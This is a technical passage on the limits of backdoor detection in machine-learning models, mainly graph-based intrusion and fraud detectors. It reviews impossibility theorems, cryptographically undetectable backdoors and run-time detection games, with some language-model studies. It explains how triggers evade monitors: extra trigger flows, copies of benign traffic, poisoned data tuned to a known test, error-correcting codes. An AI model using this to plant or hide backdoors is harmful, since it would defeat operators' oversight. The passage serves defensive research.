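A prediction monitor would not reveal the trigger. As in fraud detection, the target class (here, benign) is already the most common label, and a successful trigger makes a day with an attack look like a day without one. If the detector normally labels one flow in 1,000 as malicious, a batch of 1,000 flows has no malicious labels 37% of the time, so even a complete lack of alerts would not be unusual.

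A perturbation test has a better chance of detecting the trigger, because deleting the trigger flow should change the malicious flow's prediction back to "malicious". An organisation holds its own traffic records, so even a customer with only query access could run this test if the service accepts recorded flows. However, an attacker can easily add more trigger flows and, as with triggers that have several edges, random deletion rarely removes all of them in the same run.

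The customer could instead submit the suspicious flow with very few other flows. That might work for DoS traffic, which E-GraphSAGE can detect from a small graph, but it would work less well for Neris, where detection depends on the surrounding flows.

False alarms are also likely because nodes have few flows, about three on average in the Menti test graph of Venturi, Stabili and Marchetti. Even when an alarm is real, the operator couldn't tell from it whether the cause was a backdoor or evasion. This matters little to an operator who wants to find infected machines, but more to one deciding whether to keep the model. The test would also miss a trigger in the malicious flow's own features, as it does SPEAR's triggers.

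An anomaly score based on flow features should easily find a trigger whose feature value never occurs in clean traffic, like the one in the active-path experiments. If the trigger is a copy of a genuine benign flow, the score would rank it no higher than any other benign flow, because its features are ordinary. The connection itself may still be unusual, for instance if the infected machine has never contacted that server before. But machines contact new servers all the time, and when every port counts as a separate endpoint, a large share of normal flows involve a new node. Grouping each machine's ports together would make a new contact more informative, though the attacker could choose a server that the machine already uses.

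## What hypothesis testing says about the limits of detection

A trigger copied from genuine traffic gets an ordinary anomaly score, and a trigger with many edges tends to survive random deletion. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves that no detector can catch every backdoor, except for very simple data. The practical implications depend on the premises of the proof.

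### Four defenders

In this setup, clean examples follow a distribution $P_0$ and backdoored ones follow another distribution, $P_b$. Each example includes a label, so the attacker can change both the input and its label. The attacker poisons a fraction $\gamma$ of the $N$ training examples, so the training set follows the mixture $P_1 = (1-\gamma)P_0 + \gamma P_b$. The model is trained on clean or poisoned data with equal probability, and the defender has to work out which. The error is the average of the false-positive rate and the share of backdoors missed, so guessing gives an error of 50%.

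Pichler and colleagues compare four defenders, each of whom knows at least as much as the one before:

| What the defender has of the training data | Knowledge of clean data | Knows $P_b$? |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model | A sample | No |
| Every example | A sample | No |
| Every example | The exact distribution | No |
| Every example | The exact distribution | Yes |

A better-informed defender can always use a less-informed defender's method, so a lower bound on error for any row also holds for the rows above it, where the defender knows less. These bounds also apply to a customer with only query access, who knows less than the defender in the first row.

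### The best possible test

The defender in the last row only has to decide between two known distributions. Any rule amounts to a set $Q$ of datasets that raise an alarm, and its error is

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}P_0^N(Q) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - P_1^N(Q)\right) = \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(P_1^N(Q) - P_0^N(Q)\right)$$

where $P^N$ is the distribution of $N$ independent examples. The last bracket is the difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It can't exceed their total variation distance (TV), which is the largest such difference. The distance between datasets of $N$ examples is at most $N$ times the distance between single examples, and poisoning only a fraction $\gamma$ of them multiplies the distance by $\gamma$. Therefore

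$$R \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0^N, P_1^N) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{\gamma N}{2}\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_b)$$

With 1,000 examples, 1% of them poisoned, and a distance of 0.02, the error is at least $0.5 - 0.5 \times 0.01 \times 1000 \times 0.02 = 0.40$. Such a dataset contains about ten poisoned examples, and we can pair each with a clean draw so that the two have only a 2% chance of differing.

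The actual error depends on how the backdoored and clean data differ. If the only difference is a feature that occurs in 2% of backdoored examples and never in clean ones, the best test has an error of 40.9%. If the feature occurs in 52% of backdoored examples and 50% of clean ones, the distance is still 0.02, but the error is 49.7%. With 5,000 examples, the bound falls to zero, so it no longer limits how accurate a test could be.

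The same reasoning applies to a test on a single input. The test's power minus its false-positive rate is the difference between the probabilities of rejection under $P_b$ and $P_0$, so it is at most $\mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_b)$. If this distance is 0.02, a test with a 1% false-positive rate has a power of at most 3%, however large the calibration set is.

### Why predictions add no information

Querying the model cannot get round this limit. An operator who raises an alarm for certain predictions is really raising it for the inputs that produce them, so every test on predictions is also a test on inputs. If $f$ is the model, then

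$$\mathrm{TV}\left(f(P_0), f(P_b)\right) \le \mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_b)$$

This is a case of the data-processing inequality. The inequality also covers predictions on randomly altered copies of the input, since the random changes don't depend on whether the input carries a trigger.

Suppose a bank receives four kinds of transaction graph in these proportions:

| | Kind A | Kind B | Kind C | Kind D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
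| Clean | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Triggered | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |

The distance is 0.4, because kinds C and D make up 70% of triggered graphs and 30% of clean ones. If the model labels C and D "genuine" and the others "fake", the labels preserve the full distance. If it labels A and D "genuine", half of the triggered graphs and half of the clean ones get that label, so the labels are useless for detection.

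The inequality compares the best possible tests, and the best test on inputs requires knowing both distributions. Nobody knows them for real graphs, so a test on predictions can easily outperform the available tests on inputs. For example, RIGBD found most of the nodes poisoned by DPGBA, while outlier detection barely affected the attack. The model had learned to respond to the trigger, and its predictions summarized a complicated graph in a few useful numbers.

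The inequality restricts the attacker too. If clean inputs receive the target label 10% of the time and triggered ones always do, the two distributions of predictions are 0.9 apart, so the distributions of inputs must be at least 0.9 apart. Even with an in-distribution trigger, whose nodes may each look ordinary, the whole input must be of a kind that is uncommon in clean data. In fraud detection, where 90% of clean inputs may already receive the target label, the same argument guarantees a distance of only 0.1.

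*SpecGuard* derives a similar relation for language models. The distance between clean and triggered outputs is roughly the attack success rate multiplied by the distance when the attack succeeds. An effective trigger therefore leaves a large signal, but the defender needs to know what the model would have produced without the trigger.

### The impossibility theorem

The main theorem concerns a defender who has every training example and knows the clean distribution exactly, but doesn't know the backdoor distribution. It has four premises:

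1. The training examples are independent.
2. There are $|\mathcal{X}|$ different possible examples.
3. The clean and backdoor distributions can be any pair with a distance of at least $1-\beta$.
4. One detector must keep its error at or below $\alpha$ for every such pair.

If the number of possible examples is infinite and $\beta$ is above zero, the worst-case error is 50%, the same as guessing. If it is finite, the training set must satisfy

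$$N \ge \frac{\ln 2\alpha}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{(\ln 2\alpha)^2}{4} + (\beta|\mathcal{X}|-1)\ln\frac{1}{2\alpha}}$$

The formula doesn't include the poisoned fraction, so the limit applies even if the attacker poisons everything. Extra clean examples don't help either, because this defender already knows the clean distribution.

The proof resembles the birthday problem. Suppose there are a million equally common kinds of example. The attacker secretly picks 1,000 of them at random and draws every poisoned example from that list. The two distributions are 0.999 apart, since the list covers a thousandth of the kinds. But the defender doesn't know the list, and a poisoned dataset looks like a clean one until some kind appears twice. In a poisoned dataset of ten examples, the chance of a repeat is about 4%. By the formula, a defender who wants an error of 10% needs at least 40 examples.

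Pichler and colleagues calculated the minimum at $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.001$ for several standard datasets, including Iris (flower measurements), Adult (census records), and MNIST (handwritten digits).

| Dataset | Possible examples | Minimum training examples | Actual size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | $10^{6.35}$ | $10^{1}$ | 150 |
| Adult | $10^{21.86}$ | $10^{9}$ | about 49,000 |
| MNIST | $256^{784}$ | $10^{942}$ | 70,000 |

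The published minimum dataset sizes are rounded down, and the formula gives about 60 flowers for Iris. These sizes are necessary but may not be sufficient, so the Iris result doesn't show that 150 flowers are enough. For graphs, the minimum quickly exceeds the size of any realistic dataset as the number of nodes grows. Sixteen labelled nodes without features can be connected in $2^{120}$ ways, which gives a minimum of about $5 \times 10^{16}$ graphs.

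A corollary extends the theorem to input-level detection. Let $r$ be the smaller of two probabilities: that the model and the input are both clean, and that the model has a backdoor and the input carries the trigger. If there are infinitely many possible examples, every detector has a worst-case error of at least $r$. If one input in 1,000 carries a trigger, $r$ is 0.001. An operator who never raises an alarm also has an error of 0.001, so no detector can do better than that operator against every attacker.

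### Half the data poisoned and no alarm

Pichler and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a small example with two features and two classes. The detector combines each data point's features and label into one number, which follows a known normal distribution if the data is clean. It then uses a Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test to compare the dataset's numbers with that distribution.

The attacker knows how the detector calculates its score. The poisoned examples have wrong labels and different features, but the distribution of scores stays the same. In a dataset of 150 examples with a poisoning rate of 50%, the KS test gave a p-value of 0.24, far too high to raise an alarm, even though the poisoned data changed the classifier's decision boundary.

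The poisoned examples can still be detected by combining the features in a direction perpendicular to the original one, which puts the poisoned group about seven standard deviations from the clean group. The original test failed because the attacker could see which combination of features it used. Adding a second test would stop this attack, but the attacker in the theorem could adapt to any fixed set of tests.

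### Restricting the attacker

Pichler and colleagues conclude that useful detectors need assumptions about the attack or the data, but accept that detection can work in specific cases. They also criticise most published defences for evaluating only backdoored models and not reporting false positives on clean ones.

The theorem covers some attackers that an operator needn't worry about, because it doesn't require the attack to work. A secret list of otherwise ordinary examples gives the model no rule to apply to new inputs. A real trigger has to change predictions on inputs the model has never seen, and PRAETORIAN relies on a necessary condition of this kind. The proof also uses a clean distribution in which every possible example is equally common, whereas most of the $256^{784}$ possible MNIST images are noise and real digits are a tiny, highly structured part of them.

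The paper's achievability result shows what is possible without assumptions about the trigger. A detector with an error of at most $\alpha$ exists whenever the training set is large enough:

$$N > \frac{|\mathcal{X}|^2}{2\gamma^2(1-\beta)^2}\,\ln\frac{2|\mathcal{X}|}{\alpha}$$

This detector counts how often each possible example occurs and compares the frequencies with the known clean distribution. For a dataset like Iris, with every example poisoned, the formula gives a requirement of about 44 trillion examples. This bound is very loose. A sharper standard bound for the same detector gives about 3.1 million, which is still far more than the 150 examples in Iris.

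Restricting the possible attacks helps more than extra data. If triggered examples never coincide with clean ones ($\beta = 0$), the theorem's lower limit disappears. For example, a fixed rule can reject a molecule with an impossible number of bonds. Pichler and colleagues also prove that, if the allowed attacks make out-of-distribution detection learnable, a defender with enough clean examples can do almost as well as one who knows both distributions. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) generalises the negative result, showing that reliable detection is impossible if the clean and abnormal distributions can concentrate on any separate parts of an arbitrarily large collection of possibilities.

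*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) similarly concludes that, without structural information about the training data, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature. The paper then assumes that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data and obtains a detection method with guarantees. *RPP* (2026) certifies that it will detect a poisoned sample when the trigger and the model's response to it meet stated conditions. These guarantees hold only when their assumptions do, so the one in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* does not cover an attacker who can make the trigger weaker than some natural feature.

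### A trigger budget on a graph

If a trigger can attach to a graph through only a limited number of links, a defender can check every possibility. Suppose a node has 14 links, and the attacker can use at most three of them to attach a trigger. There are 469 ways to remove one, two or three links. Submitting all 469 altered graphs guarantees that the trigger is completely detached in at least one, whereas random deletion does not. With up to five trigger links, the defender needs to submit 3,472 graphs.

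Even a defender who is certain to remove the trigger may not detect it. The more copies the defender tests, the more likely it is that one of them changes a clean node's prediction, so the defender has to raise the alarm threshold. The number of copies also grows quickly with the number of links. A node with 100 links needs 166,750 copies to cover triggers with up to three links. A budget on nodes and edges doesn't limit the features. If the features can take infinitely many values, the achievability result still doesn't apply, and the defender has to rely on the trigger's effect on the prediction.

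Statisticians study the related problem of detecting a small graph hidden in a large random one. *Detecting Arbitrary Planted Subgraphs in Random Graphs* (2025) considers hidden graphs of any shape and distinguishes the limits set by the data from the limits of efficient algorithms. In *Robust Detection of Planted Subgraphs in Semi-Random Models* (2025), an adversary can also remove edges outside the hidden graph. Detection then becomes statistically impossible if the hidden graph has far fewer edges per node than the logarithm of its size. Stars, paths and regular trees all fall below this threshold, although they can be detectable without the adversary. For denser graphs, the best test still works but requires a lot of computation.

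These results suggest that sparse triggers are harder to find from structure alone, especially if the attacker can delete edges to hide them. Attackers generally can't delete edges in network traffic. But the theory describes very large graphs with randomly placed edges, so it gives no usable threshold for a five-node trigger in a real network.

### Backdoors hidden by cryptography

The limits described so far apply to defenders with unlimited computing power. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) study backdoors that such a defender could find but one with realistic computing power could not. Their attacker is the company that trains the model.

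"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a backdoor based on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the public key can check. The model behaves normally unless its input contains a valid signature. A customer would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original, so no feasible number of queries would expose the backdoor. Another construction tampers only with the random numbers used in training. It applies to certain networks with one hidden layer, and no efficient test can distinguish the result from a normally trained model, even with access to the weights and training data. This guarantee depends on the assumed difficulty of mathematical problems that also underlie modern encryption.

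Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, give a stronger result for one class of deep networks. The backdoored and honest models are close in total variation distance, so even a test with unlimited computing power can't reliably tell them apart. If the first layer compresses $n$ numbers to $m$, the distance is about $\sqrt{m/n}$, leaving out constants and logarithms. Compressing 10,000 numbers to 100 would give a distance of about 0.1, and any test of the model would be wrong at least 45% of the time. The result requires that the first layer be random and fixed, and that the later layers not distort distances too much. The backdoor lets the attacker find very different inputs with nearly identical outputs, but doesn't directly provide a target class.

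Whether a backdoor is undetectable also depends on which clean models the backdoored model is compared with. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) requires the backdoored model to be indistinguishable from a chosen collection of clean models, which need not resemble the models that normal training produces. A buyer who knows what normal training produces might therefore still notice that the model is unusual. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) implements one of Goldwasser and colleagues' constructions and applies statistical tests to its weights and outputs. Such tests can reveal a faulty implementation, but passing them cannot prove that a backdoor is undetectable.

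None of these constructions is for a GNN, and most graph attacks only poison the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues think poisoning is unlikely to produce an undetectable backdoor. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) argues that if a model can learn a trigger's defining rule from labelled examples, a defender with as many examples can learn it too by running the same training procedure. Poisoning therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

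Kaneko tested two rules with secret keys on four language models. The attack and the defender's reconstruction of the rule became more successful together with the simpler key, but both stayed at chance with the cryptographically hard one. But the argument concerns reconstructing the rule and assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of triggers, which an operator trying to catch the first triggered input does not have.

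### Seeing the triggered input

A customer who tests a model before using it probably won't encounter a trigger. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) argues that such testing cannot provide worst-case guarantees on its own, because a model can pass every test and still behave badly under conditions the tests don't include. Detection is easier at run time, when the operator has the suspicious input.

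With the signature construction, for example, small changes to a triggered input should invalidate the signature and return the prediction to normal, so a perturbation test could expose the trigger using queries alone. Goldwasser and colleagues note, however, that error-correcting codes can make the trigger withstand small changes. They also analyse a form of randomised smoothing that neutralises triggers that are small compared with the noise, but an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger.

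*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) analyses detection at run time as a game. The attacker chooses a normal function, then receives a random input as the trigger. They must alter the function so that its answer changes on the trigger, but on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all inputs. The defender receives either the normal function with a random input or the altered function with its trigger, and must decide which.

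The result depends on the VC dimension $d$, the largest number of inputs that the available functions can label in every possible way. A defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time if $\varepsilon$, the fraction of inputs whose labels the backdoor changes, is much smaller than $1/d$. The defender repeatedly learns a new function from the suspect model's labels on random inputs and uses it to predict the label of the suspicious input. If most of these predictions differ from the model's label, the defender raises an alarm. With $d = 1{,}000$, the proof gives a success rate of about 98.5% when the backdoor changes at most one input in a million, but no useful guarantee when it changes one in 10,000.

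This strategy needs only labels and ordinary inputs, so in principle a customer with query access could use it. But large neural networks have a very high VC dimension, and the proof requires a random trigger, whereas graph attackers usually choose theirs. Christiano and colleagues explain that an attacker who can choose the trigger could too easily insert an undetectable backdoor.

Limited computing power makes defence even harder. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can win the game for all circuits of reasonable size, even with a complete description of the circuit. For small decision trees with uniformly random inputs, a defender can win efficiently by checking how deep the input goes in the tree. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether efficient detection is possible for shallow circuits, which lie between these two cases.
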